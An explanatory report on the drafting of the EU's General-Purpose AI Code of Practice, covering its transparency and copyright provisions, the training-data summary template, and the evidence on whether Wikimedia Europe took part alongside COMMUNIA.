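# Wikimedia Europe and the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

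## How the Code was drafted and what part Wikimedia Europe took

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook that shows AI developers how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. It covers general-purpose AI models (such as large language models), which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Independent experts drafted the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models, organised the work and invited companies, associations and academics to comment. Wikimedia Europe, a Brussels association of Wikimedia organisations, followed the process and reported on it to the Wikimedia movement, but it is less clear whether it also took part.

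### Wikimedia Europe and the Wikimedia Foundation

Volunteers and supporters of Wikipedia and its sister projects have formed national chapters, user groups and thematic organisations, which the movement calls affiliates. In July 2022, representatives of 21 European affiliates committed to founding a joint body, Wikimedia Europe. It gained formal recognition as an international non-profit association under Belgian law on 13 January 2023 and had 31 member affiliates by April 2025. On Meta-Wiki, the movement's coordination site, Wikimedia Europe listed five staff and a 2025 budget of €800,000. It continues the policy work of the Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU, which had already been active in Brussels for about a decade.

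In *Wikimedia Europe monitors access to free knowledge in Brussels*, policy director Dimitar Dimitrov (2025) said the association's main task was to monitor EU legislation that would affect free knowledge, and Wikimedia projects in particular. He added that this often means explaining to lawmakers how rules designed for large commercial platforms could harm collaborative, non-commercial projects.

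Wikipedia is run by the Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit that is separate from Wikimedia Europe and carries the legal duties of a platform operator. In November 2024, Dimitrov ("Dimi") and Michele Failla, Wikimedia Europe's lead adviser on EU law and policy, reported to Wikimedia's public policy mailing list that the Foundation had to commission an audit of Wikipedia and publish the results under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on content moderation. Their monthly account of EU affairs, the monitoring report, is the main source for Wikimedia Europe's views on the Code. The Foundation and Wikimedia Europe sometimes prepare submissions to the Commission together and sometimes file separately, so the position of one is not necessarily the position of the other.

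### What Articles 53 and 56 of the AI Act require

Article 53 of the AI Act places four duties on every provider, meaning a company or body that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. The AI Office explained these duties in a 2024 questionnaire. The copy filled in by COMMUNIA, a copyright-reform association, is public as *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024).

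- A provider must keep technical documentation about the model up to date and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- It must give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what the model can do and can meet their own legal obligations.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis (the text and data mining exception) unless the rights holder has opted out, and the policy must explain how the provider detects and respects opt-outs.
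- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of the most capable or widely used models, which may carry what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk.

The Act lists the items that belong in the documentation but leaves providers to work out other questions, such as how much detail will satisfy the AI Office and which of the many technical opt-out signals they must obey. Codes of practice exist to fill such gaps. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the writing of codes at EU level, as lawyers at Latham & Watkins explained in *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The first code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

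The Code is not legislation, and signing it is voluntary. A provider that signs can point to the Code as evidence of compliance with the Act. A provider that does not sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance by other means, and may face closer scrutiny from regulators, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In July 2025, Dimi and Michele mistakenly described the finished text as "a delegated act under the AI regulation", which is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in a law.

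The Code also does not include the template for the training-data summary. The AI Office wrote the template in parallel, but let participants in the drafting comment on a preliminary structure until 31 January 2025.

### From consultation to publication

In the summer of 2024 the European AI Office offered two ways to contribute to the Code. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, rights holders' organisations and academics to apply by 25 August to follow the drafting from beginning to end. The AI Office also ran a public consultation, which was open to those without a place in the drafting. It extended the consultation's deadline from 10 to 18 September and received about 430 responses, which were used to prepare the first draft.

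Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), only eligible stakeholders who had signed up by the August deadline could attend. Four working groups then took over the work, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their remits. Working Group 1, co-chaired by Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, covered transparency and copyright, which concern every provider. The other three covered identifying and assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it inside a company.

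The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. Participants commented on it in the meetings or through an online survey. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which began on 23 October, before any draft existed.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The four working groups met between 18 and 21 November, the plenary met on 22 November, and the survey closed at noon on 28 November, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* had announced. Organisations had two weeks to read the draft, attend the meetings and answer the survey. The second draft followed on 19 December, with a survey deadline of 15 January, so most of the comment period fell over Christmas and New Year. In this round the AI Office asked participants to comment on the sections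 that matched their working groups, so an organisation with views on copyright needed a place in Working Group 1. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, and the groups met in the week of 17 March. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a progress page from that month, still gave May as the earliest date for the final version.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, later confirmed that the Code was adequate for its purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In a farewell message to participants, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 feedback responses across the three drafts. The picture-industry association CEPIC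 reposted the message in its *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### The evidence for Wikimedia Europe's participation

A search of Wikimedia Europe's website, Meta-Wiki, Wikimedia Commons and the organisation's monitoring reports found no sign that it registered for the drafting, spoke in a meeting or answered a survey, though it may still have taken part. For the 2024 consultation, the AI Office promised only a summary of aggregated results, without quoting respondents, so Wikimedia Europe could have answered without leaving a record that is easy to find. It may also have registered, which could be checked against the list of participating professional organisations linked from the Commission's progress page. The AI Office may not have enforced the August deadline strictly, since it accepted COMMUNIA, which wrote in mid-September that it had applied "earlier this month".

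Some of the chairs' contacts took place outside the official meetings. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* covers his conversations about the copyright rules between November 2024 and June 2025. The list includes OpenAI, Meta, Getty Images, the German press agency dpa and several governments. It does not include Wikimedia Europe, although two online meetings have no name beside them. On 26 February 2025 Peukert discussed the second draft with the Open Future Foundation, whose director of strategy, Alek Tarkowski, now sits on Wikimedia Europe's board. That meeting cannot count as Wikimedia Europe's, because the two organisations are separate and Tarkowski joined the board only that June, as Open Future's *Alek Tarkowski joins the Board of Wikimedia Europe* (2025) announced.

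The lack of evidence is more telling because the association tends to publicise its submissions. In March 2025 Dimi and Michele linked to Wikimedia Europe's comments on geo-blocking, the practice of restricting online content by country, and mentioned that Wikimedia UK had answered a British consultation on copyright and AI. In May Dimi linked to its feedback on the European Democracy Shield, a Commission plan against disinformation and foreign interference. The July report that covered the finished Code also linked to a Wikimedia Europe submission on media freedom rules, but did not claim any part in the Code. Other civil-society groups did claim one. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* mentions the group's seat in the copyright working group and links to its reports on all three drafts. It seems likely that Wikimedia Europe filed nothing substantial under its own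 name, but this is inferred from its habit of publicising submissions and could be wrong.

The monitoring reports give a better idea of how closely Wikimedia Europe was following the drafting. In September 2024, Dimi and Michele discussed copyright and AI, including a Commission idea for a central registry of opt-outs, but did not mention the consultation or the kick-off. They first referred to part of the drafting a month later, when they noted that the AI Office had gathered model providers for a workshop and that copyright had quickly become one of its two main topics, alongside risk mitigation.

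For the next four months Dimi and Michele wrote nothing about the drafts. The November report covered platform audits, the new Commission and child protection. In December Dimi and Michele (2024) discussed copyright opt-outs, and in January Dimi and Michele (2025) described a Commission tender for a study of an opt-out registry. Working Group 1 was dealing with closely related questions that month, but they did not connect the two. In February they covered the Commission's decision to withdraw a proposed AI liability law, again without mentioning the Code.

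Wikimedia Europe first quoted from the Code in its monthly reports in March 2025, when the third draft was out, and in the same report it doubted that large parts of the industry would ever adopt the Code. Two of the three survey rounds had closed by then. Wikimedia Europe had not used its monthly reports to ask the movement for views on the first two drafts, though it may have asked privately.

The April report was the first to give the Code its own section. Dimi called the Code a voluntary rulebook under heavy pressure from the US government and many technology companies. He wrote that the exercise "doesn't affect us immediately and directly", though it would have effects. This is legally sound, because the Code is addressed to developers of models and Wikimedia Europe is not one. But he added that AI affects how people gather, generate and share information, which matters to Wikimedia,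 and that partners and government officials were regularly asking members of the movement about it. He wrote that the movement lacked "a coherent and shared view" and urged it to try to find one.

The association's Meta-Wiki profile from the same year suggests the same thing. Wikimedia Europe said there that it was part of many discussions and consultations on AI, including on the use of Wikimedia content for training, but it did not name the Code. Its challenge for 2025 was to "pull all these loose threads in a coherent strategy and message". A body that speaks for 31 affiliates would have struggled to answer a detailed survey on training data and opt-outs before it had done that. This may be why no response has surfaced, although Dimi did not give this reason.

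### COMMUNIA's submissions and Wikimedia Europe's membership

Detailed responses from this part of civil society came from COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and for users' rights in copyright. Its members include Wikimedia Europe, the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Internet Archive, and it shares an office with Wikimedia Europe in the Brussels headquarters of the digital-rights network EDRi. In its annual report for 2024, COMMUNIA (2025) recorded that the AI Office had accepted it as a stakeholder and that it had attended every copyright-related session held up to then. It answered the consultation on 16 September 2024, filed comments on the first draft on 28 November, an hour before the deadline, and answered the Working Group 1 survey on the second draft on 15 January 2025. It later described its role in the discussions as active.

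COMMUNIA responded in detail and Wikimedia Europe apparently did not. This may be because COMMUNIA works almost entirely on copyright, while Wikimedia Europe's two policy staff also had to follow child protection, content moderation, data protection and geo-blocking. Size does not explain the difference, since COMMUNIA had three core staff in 2024, fewer than Wikimedia Europe, and spent about €365,000 that year.

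The documents do not support treating COMMUNIA's answers as Wikimedia Europe's. The consultation form had room for the names of several organisations, but COMMUNIA entered only its own and mentioned Wikimedia Europe further down as an example of a member. In the annual report, COMMUNIA claimed a consensus among members for its proposals for a Digital Knowledge Act, a law it wants for libraries, universities and archives, but not for its submissions on the Code. It also said that it had shared its consultation answers with other civil-society organisations and that these had influenced their submissions, but it did not name the organisations.

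In its own statements, Wikimedia Europe expressed approval only after the fact. In the July 2025 report, Dimi and Michele referred readers who wanted a closer look at the final Code to COMMUNIA's "excellent assessment". This is good evidence that they trusted COMMUNIA's analysis of the finished text, but it does not show that Wikimedia Europe had helped write the earlier responses or agreed with each of them.

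## What providers must disclose about their models and training data

The AI Act requires providers to document their models and to publish a summary of their training data. The documentation, which the Code's transparency chapter covers, goes only to regulators and companies building on the model. The public summary follows a separate template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code.

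The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template, unlike the Code, is mandatory. Open-source developers must publish the summary, but they need not keep the documentation unless their model carries systemic risk.

### Documentation for regulators and companies that build on a model

Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, the co-chair and vice-chair responsible for the transparency chapter, put the documentation into a single Model Documentation Form. In the form, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), a provider records the model's size and design, licence, intended uses, training process, training data, computing power and energy use. Crosses beside each item show who may see it. Companies that build on the model receive the items marked for them without asking. The AI Office must request its items and give a legal basis and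 a purpose, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. All of them must keep the information confidential.

For training data, the final form divides the information like this:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data (text, images, audio, video) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Categories of source, such as web crawling or public datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
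| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject, geography and language of the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Checks for unsuitable data and bias | Yes | Yes | No |

Providers don't have to make any of this public. Those that sign the Code must publish contact details for requests, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing more. The wording on publication was just as weak in the first draft.

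The list of items changed much more. The first draft had a table of fairly broad entries, which the chairs made far more specific in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024. Under that draft, regulators could have asked for the names of a provider's crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) and how each one treated robots.txt, the file that lists pages crawlers should not fetch. They could also have asked which firms supplied human annotators, how many people those firms used and where, and what share of the data came from each source. Companies building on the model would have received a general description of the data and the dates of collection.

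In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) replaced the table with the first version of the form, which omitted most of that detail. The crawler names, annotation firms, collection dates and shares by source were gone. So were the description of how the provider dealt with copyrighted material in its data, the location of its hardware and its estimated emissions. Test results remained only for models with systemic risk. One useful addition was a list of any other general-purpose models on which the new model was built.

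The most serious of these cuts is probably the removal of each source's share of the data. The AI Office can learn from the form that a provider crawled the web, but not whether crawling supplied a tenth of the data or nearly all of it. The office can still ask for more information if its work requires it.

The final version made smaller changes. The chairs moved the extra items for systemic-risk models to the safety and security chapter and specified more heavily rounded figures for national authorities than for the AI Office. They removed a question about which of the provider's own products had supplied user data. Providers must normally answer requests for further information from companies building on their models within 14 days, where the third draft had said only "in a timely manner". Signatories may also keep the same information in their own format.

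### The public summary of training data

The summary is meant for people outside the industry. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists copyright holders first among those with an interest in it, but also mentions people whose personal data may have been used to train a model, researchers, and companies concerned about bias or competition. A provider must publish the summary on its website by the time it places the model on the EU market. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027.

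How much the public learns depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets.** The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset that anyone can download free of charge. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that the provider used. The provider describes the smaller ones in general terms.
- **Scraped websites.** The provider must name its crawlers, explain their behaviour and give the dates of collection. It must also list the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. For small and medium-sized companies the figure is 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
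- **Licensed and private data.** For data licensed commercially from rights holders, the provider says only that such deals exist and what type of data they cover. It names other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.
- **User data and synthetic data.** The provider must say whether it trained on users' interactions with its products, and name any commercially available general-purpose models whose output it used for training.

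Several details dropped from the Code's documentation, including crawler names and collection dates, reappeared in a compulsory public document, but the share of data from each source did not. Providers report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (word fragments).

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found five published summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of these companies had released updated models. They risked little by waiting, because the AI Office could not start enforcing the duty until 2 August 2026. From that date, a provider without a proper summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

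### The ISBN proposal and Wikimedia Europe's response

In Wikimedia Europe's May 2025 monitoring report, two months before the template came out, Dimi wrote that Italy, Spain and Portugal were urging the Commission to require unique identifiers in providers' reports on training data. Their example was the ISBN, which identifies an edition of a book. Such identifiers would have made the summary much more detailed, and the three governments claimed that they would help to track and limit the use of protected works. Dimi noted that the AI Act already obliged developers to publish information about their sources, "but the obligation is vague", which was a fair criticism before the template settled the detail.

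Dimi did not say whether Wikimedia Europe supported the proposal. He wrote that the organisation cares about information integrity and the ability to trace sources, and worries about AI models inventing citations, including ISBNs. But he described the organisation as "traditionally very sceptical" of extending intellectual property rights, or related requirements that make it harder to share knowledge.

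He did not explain how these aims conflict, but a list of ISBNs would bring them into conflict. A reader could use it to check whether a particular book was in the training data, much as a Wikipedia reader can check a footnote. A publisher could search the same list for its whole catalogue and press for payment, even where the text and data mining exception allowed the copying. Small teams and open-source developers would also have to compile the list, because they must publish a summary like everyone else. They would often have no ISBN to report, since web pages, photographs and older books don't have one.

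A list of books used in training would also have been of limited use for tracing sources. It would not show which source a particular answer came from, and it would not stop a model from inventing an ISBN.

The Commission did not adopt the idea, reasoning that details of specific works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires, though a provider may add them voluntarily. This avoided the burden that Wikimedia Europe was wary of, but nobody can use the summary to check whether a model trained on a given book or article.

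### COMMUNIA's requests and the providers' objections

COMMUNIA argued in its own name for more public disclosure throughout the drafting. On the European Commission's survey form for the first draft, it left empty the comment boxes on documentation for regulators and other companies. It complained instead that the draft had no connection to the public summary, and said it could not assess a measure on recording data sources without seeing the template. It also said the summary duty goes beyond the interests of copyright holders. It raised the summary even though the AI Office had told participants that the survey did not cover it. In *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), COMMUNIA again complained of the lack of connection to the summary, but about the transparency measures as a whole.

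COMMUNIA's answers on the second draft, *WG 1* (2025), again contain no written comments on the documentation. It made its requests under copyright, where the draft already committed providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy and the names of their crawlers. COMMUNIA wanted each provider to publish a single document listing all its crawlers, the piracy websites it excluded from crawling, and the opt-out methods it honoured, with the date it began honouring each method. It argued that internal records are of no use to rights holders who cannot see them.

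In *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA objected that the third draft now only "encouraged" providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy. The draft also replaced the commitment to publish information on crawlers and opt-outs with a commitment to take reasonable measures to let affected rights holders obtain it. The final text kept this approach, which COMMUNIA called "a missed opportunity" in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

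COMMUNIA published that verdict on 21 July, three days before the template came out. COMMUNIA got part of what it wanted, since providers must now name their crawlers and describe the opt-out methods they honour. But they still do not have to list the piracy sites they exclude or give website owners early warning. A provider may wait until a model's release to publish the summary, when it is too late for website owners who learn a crawler's name to keep their pages out of that model.

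According to COMMUNIA's account of the consultation on the template, providers opposed naming any scraped domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets counted as large, while civil-society groups and rights holders asked for complete lists. The Commission kept the 10% share of domains that the AI Office had proposed and set a fixed threshold for large datasets. COMMUNIA also pointed out that the AI Office could decide the contents of the template, whereas the Code could include only what providers were willing to sign. That probably explains why the stricter public disclosures ended up in the template.

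The main arguments for requiring less disclosure were trade secrets and the cost of compliance. The Commission accepted both in part. It does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of their data sources, to protect commercially sensitive information about how they select data and train their models. It asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders, as parties to the contracts, already know what they licensed. Smaller companies list fewer domains, and providers of older models may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

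Providers have a stronger case for keeping their mix of data secret, since a competitor could copy it, than for withholding the names of public websites. A provider that runs its own crawlers should also be able to list the domains without much trouble.

Industry was divided on transparency. Some technology associations still saw "serious issues" in the third draft, including transparency, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. By contrast, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, was concerned that the draft reduced transparency requirements overall and so disadvantaged smaller organisations, according to its *EU AI Act* (2025).

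### An example: training on Wikipedia and on copies of it

Suppose a large provider trains a text model on a Wikipedia download of 20 billion tokens. It also crawls 5 million internet domains, some of which have copied Wikipedia articles.

On the Model Documentation Form, which the public does not see, the provider ticks "publicly available datasets" and "web crawling". The AI Office and national authorities can request this information, and companies building on the model receive it automatically. Those companies also get a description of how the provider processed the data, which might mention the removal of duplicate pages. Regulators can request the provider's account of how it obtained and selected the data (the recommended length is about 300 words). The provider might name Wikipedia there, but the form requires a description of methods, not the names of datasets.

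In the public summary, the Wikipedia download counts as a public dataset, so the 3% rule applies, and the threshold rises with the total size of the provider's public text datasets after filtering. If those datasets total 500 billion tokens, the threshold is 15 billion, and the provider must name the Wikipedia download and link to it. If they total 1 trillion tokens, the threshold is 30 billion, and the provider can cover the same download in a general description that doesn't mention Wikipedia.

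Wikipedia pages that other websites have copied fall under the rules for scraped websites. The provider lists the 500,000 domains from which it took the most content. A big site that mirrors Wikipedia would probably be listed under its own name, and the list would not show that the text came from Wikipedia. A blog that had copied ten articles would almost certainly not appear. If the provider had taken the pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, it would report the archive as a public dataset and would not have to list any of the archive's domains.

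The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about domains missing from the list. The recommendation covers sites where rights holders have made their own works available, so a Wikipedia editor who asks about a copy that somebody else posted may not get an answer. The duty to disclose covers only training, so the summary need not mention Wikipedia articles that the provider's chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

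## Copyright rules for collecting training data and for model outputs

The Code's copyright chapter sets out what a provider's copyright policy should contain. Alexander Peukert drafted the chapter with Céline Castets-Renard, the vice-chair responsible for copyright. The chapter cannot change copyright law, so a provider could follow all of it and still infringe copyright.

### The text and data mining exception and free licences

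Copying a protected work normally requires the rights holder's permission. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining of lawfully accessible works, unless the rights holder has opted out. The directive defines such mining as "any automated analytical technique" for generating information, such as patterns and trends, from digital text and data. Rights holders can opt out for online works with a machine-readable signal. They cannot opt out of mining for scientific research, which has its own exception in Article 3.

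The Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether Article 4 covers the training of large language models. The first case to raise the question is between Like Company, a press publisher, and Google, over the Gemini chatbot. An Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the Court, gave his opinion in November. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, called the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He still addressed them but warned that some of his views were provisional. He took training to involve copying protected works, but found that this neither conflicts with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms rights holders. Copyright exceptions must pass both tests, so his opinion favours developers.

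Publishers earn money by controlling who can copy their works. An opt-out lets them keep those works out of training or charge for their use, so they want opt-outs that are easy to make and hard to ignore. Wikipedia's volunteers release their text under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it if they credit the authors and share adapted versions on the same terms. The volunteers have no licence fees to protect and rely on copyright exceptions when they quote protected sources, but they could lose credit for their work.

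The Article 4 exception may weaken Wikimedia volunteers' claim to credit. A free licence permits reuse on condition of attribution, but a developer who relies on Article 4 needs no permission and so arguably doesn't have to give attribution for the copying. Opting out would be awkward for volunteers who want others to reuse their work. It would also be hard to organise, because the volunteers hold the copyright in what they write while the Wikimedia Foundation controls the site's robots.txt.

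Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for a Commission consultation, suggests what the free-licence movement might ask for. The organisation, which publishes free licences, proposed best practices for transparency and attribution, tools for setting conditions on access, and a levy to support open information. It did not want the levy to give rights holders a right to payment.

### The copyright measures in each draft

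The table compares the European AI Office's first draft, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third draft by Peukert and Castets-Renard, and their final chapter.

| Measure | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Internal policy for the model's whole life | Same, plus a public summary | Single document; public summary optional | As in third draft |
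| Robots.txt | Follow it | Follow it | Follow it and any later version | Follow it and later versions that prove workable |
| Other opt-out signals | Best efforts | Best efforts, depending on provider's size | Best efforts for recognised protocols | Full commitment for recognised protocols |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures, guided by a Commission watch list | Reasonable measures against "widely known" sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude sites identified by courts or authorities | Exclude sites identified by courts or authorities |
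| Third-party datasets | Checks before signing a contract | Assurances from suppliers, or checks on samples | Ask whether the supplier's crawler followed robots.txt | No measure |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable measures, including contract terms | Best efforts to prevent overfitting | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation | Appropriate technical safeguards |
| Complaints | Contact point and complaint handling | Complaints about the use of specific works | Complaints about breaches of the Code | Same, with a duty to act on them |

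The policy changed little apart from the public summary. The final text adds that signatories must check their measures against each member state's copyright law before copying works there. COMMUNIA was mostly satisfied with the first version, but its response to the second draft warned that the policy might be unworkable for open-source developers, because other people can copy and redistribute their models.

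### Robots.txt and other opt-out signals

Robots.txt is the only opt-out signal that the Code names. Peukert defended this choice, saying that robots.txt was the only international standard available and the only technical solution in large-scale use. COMMUNIA listed the faults of robots.txt on the European Commission's survey form for the first draft. Only whoever controls a website can set the file, and that is often not the author. The file cannot deal with embedded media files, and it is of little use for music and film, which mostly reach people through other channels. Website owners also cannot use it to refuse AI training in general, so they have to name each crawler, often without knowing which crawlers exist or what they are for.

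COMMUNIA therefore asked for the same level of commitment to every suitable machine-readable opt-out. Rights holders, who often disagree with COMMUNIA about copyright, also opposed the special status of robots.txt. In *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA accepted robots.txt as a minimum for the time being, but wanted signatories to commit to any standard that emerged later and suggested that the AI Office keep a list. When the Code's third draft still offered only "best efforts" for other signals, COMMUNIA replied that neither the directive nor the AI Act limits opt-outs to international standards.

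The final text removed the words "best efforts", as COMMUNIA had asked, but the full commitment covers only protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable, widely used by rights holders and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. AI providers take part in those discussions, so they can delay a protocol they dislike. The first draft would have given the Commission more power by letting it publish solutions that providers "are expected to honour".

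COMMUNIA also wanted the Code to define what happens after an opt-out. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed that providers remove every copy of the work from their training data and stop using it for new models. Providers would not have to make existing models "unlearn" the work, which COMMUNIA considered technically impossible. The final text requires compliance with opt-outs but does not settle these points.

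Website owners may also worry that blocking an AI crawler will cost them visitors from search engines. The first draft committed companies with a search engine to prevent this, but every later version only encouraged them to try. COMMUNIA had objected that the first draft overlooked crawlers that serve several purposes, and argued that a signal specific to AI training would solve the problem more neatly.

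### Paywalls, piracy sites and third-party datasets

Under the second draft, signatories would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to protected works. Rights holders thought this wording lowered their protection, while others feared it narrowed the exception. COMMUNIA argued that lawful access might require no more than avoiding illegal means, and that only the Court of Justice could define the term. From the third draft onwards, signatories instead promise not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls. COMMUNIA welcomed the change, which also gives providers a much clearer rule.

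On piracy, COMMUNIA objected mainly to the first draft's use of the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. The Commission compiles this list from stakeholders' reports, without finding that the listed sites broke the law. The second draft dropped the list, and the third relied on decisions by courts and public authorities in the European Economic Area.

The final clause is stricter because it requires signatories to exclude the sites, not just make reasonable efforts to do so. It also drops the condition that a site have "no substantial legitimate uses". Instead, a court or authority must have recognised the site as a persistent and repeated infringer on a commercial scale. The clause could therefore cover a site that also hosts plenty of lawful material, which matters for access to knowledge.

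The checks on third-party datasets disappeared. COMMUNIA had asked for an exemption for freely licensed datasets, because a model developer cannot impose conditions on somebody who offers data to everyone. The second draft largely met this concern by making the provider responsible for checking public datasets. The third draft limited providers' checks to whether the supplier's crawler had followed robots.txt. According to COMMUNIA, Peukert said at the last plenary that he was considering dropping the measure because all stakeholder groups had criticised it.

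The final text leaves a large gap because signatories promise no particular steps to check data from sources other than web crawling, though copyright law still applies to that data. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) had already criticised the third draft for applying its opt-out and piracy measures only to web crawling. Its example was Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download book collections that included many pirated copies.

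### Infringing outputs and complaints

A model's output can infringe copyright when it reproduces a protected work from the training data. The first draft encouraged providers to avoid overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely. It also encouraged them to supply their models only to companies that promised to prevent repeated outputs "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works.

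Model providers and civil-society groups objected that the AI Act requires a copyright policy from model providers but not from companies that build on their models. COMMUNIA added that an output can resemble a protected work without infringing copyright, for example if it is a quotation or parody. It feared companies would install filters that blocked lawful uses. The second draft dropped the contract terms but kept the measure on overfitting, which COMMUNIA also wanted removed. The third draft dealt only with memorisation that led a model to produce infringing outputs repeatedly, and COMMUNIA welcomed this.

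Peukert later had doubts about the term "memorisation" because it is technical and has no legal definition. The final text requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". This wording leaves room for lawful quotation and parody, but it does not specify the safeguards, so a provider could still choose a crude filter.

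Providers must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms. COMMUNIA had pointed out that open-source developers cannot restrict uses this way without breaking the principles of open-source licensing. The third draft exempted them, and under the final text they need only warn users in the documentation.

The complaints measure also changed, though less obviously. The first draft recommended a contact point for rights holders, according to Wolters Kluwer's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released*. The second draft would have let rights holders complain that a provider had used a particular work without authorisation, although smaller companies would not have had to accept such complaints. The final text covers complaints that a provider has broken its commitments under the chapter. Providers must handle these complaints diligently and within a reasonable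 time, unless the complaints are plainly unfounded or repeat an earlier one. The chapter contains no commitment on attribution, so a Wikipedia author who complained only about missing credit would probably get nowhere.

### Creators' groups and Bruegel on the third draft

Creators' groups thought the third draft was far too weak. *From bad to worse*, by the picture agencies' group CEPIC, called it a "serious regression" from the second draft and warned that AI systems would reproduce creators' work without permission or payment. CEPIC had reason to complain, because the third draft had weakened the dataset checks and made the public summary of the copyright policy optional. But it went too far in claiming that creators would be unable to seek redress in court, because the draft expressly left the enforcement of copyright law unchanged.

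Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, found the same draft too restrictive. The draft did go beyond the wording of the AI Act, at least on outputs. Article 53 does not mention outputs, although a policy to comply with copyright law could reasonably cover them.

COMMUNIA took a middle position and called the draft "a mixed bag". It approved of the changes on lawful access and outputs, which protected users, but agreed with creators that the opt-out measures were inadequate.

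### Wikimedia Europe's remarks during the drafting

Wikimedia Europe commented on copyright in several monitoring reports during the drafting. In October 2024, before the first draft, Dimi and Michele predicted that the EU was unlikely to reform copyright law or the AI Act in the current legislative period. They expected it to promote licensing deals instead. They also expected an attempt to fix the opt-out, "possibly through technical specifications", because of claims that some language models did not comply with it. Henna Virkkunen, who was about to become technology commissioner, had just told lawmakers that she would not rule out reopening copyright law but wanted to try licensing and mediation.

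In December, Dimi and Michele wrote that the opt-out "doesn't always seem to work smoothly". They mentioned a proposal from the French technology lobby to replace it with extended licensing, under which a collecting society can also license works by authors who are not its members. They did not comment on the idea, though it could leave developers paying for works released for free.

In March 2025, Dimi and Michele quoted the third draft's clause on piracy sites without saying whether they supported it. They quoted none of the draft's other copyright measures. In the same report, they noted that Wikimédia France had published an open letter because the French culture ministry had invited only collecting societies to a roundtable on AI and copyright. They explained that the subject mattered to Wikimedia because AI would heavily influence future copyright reforms.

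The remarks show that Wikimedia Europe understood the main copyright dispute early. However, they are forecasts and news items for the Wikimedia movement, and Wikimedia Europe did not use them to ask the drafters for any changes.

### An example: a crawler visits three websites

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code sends out its own crawler to collect training data.

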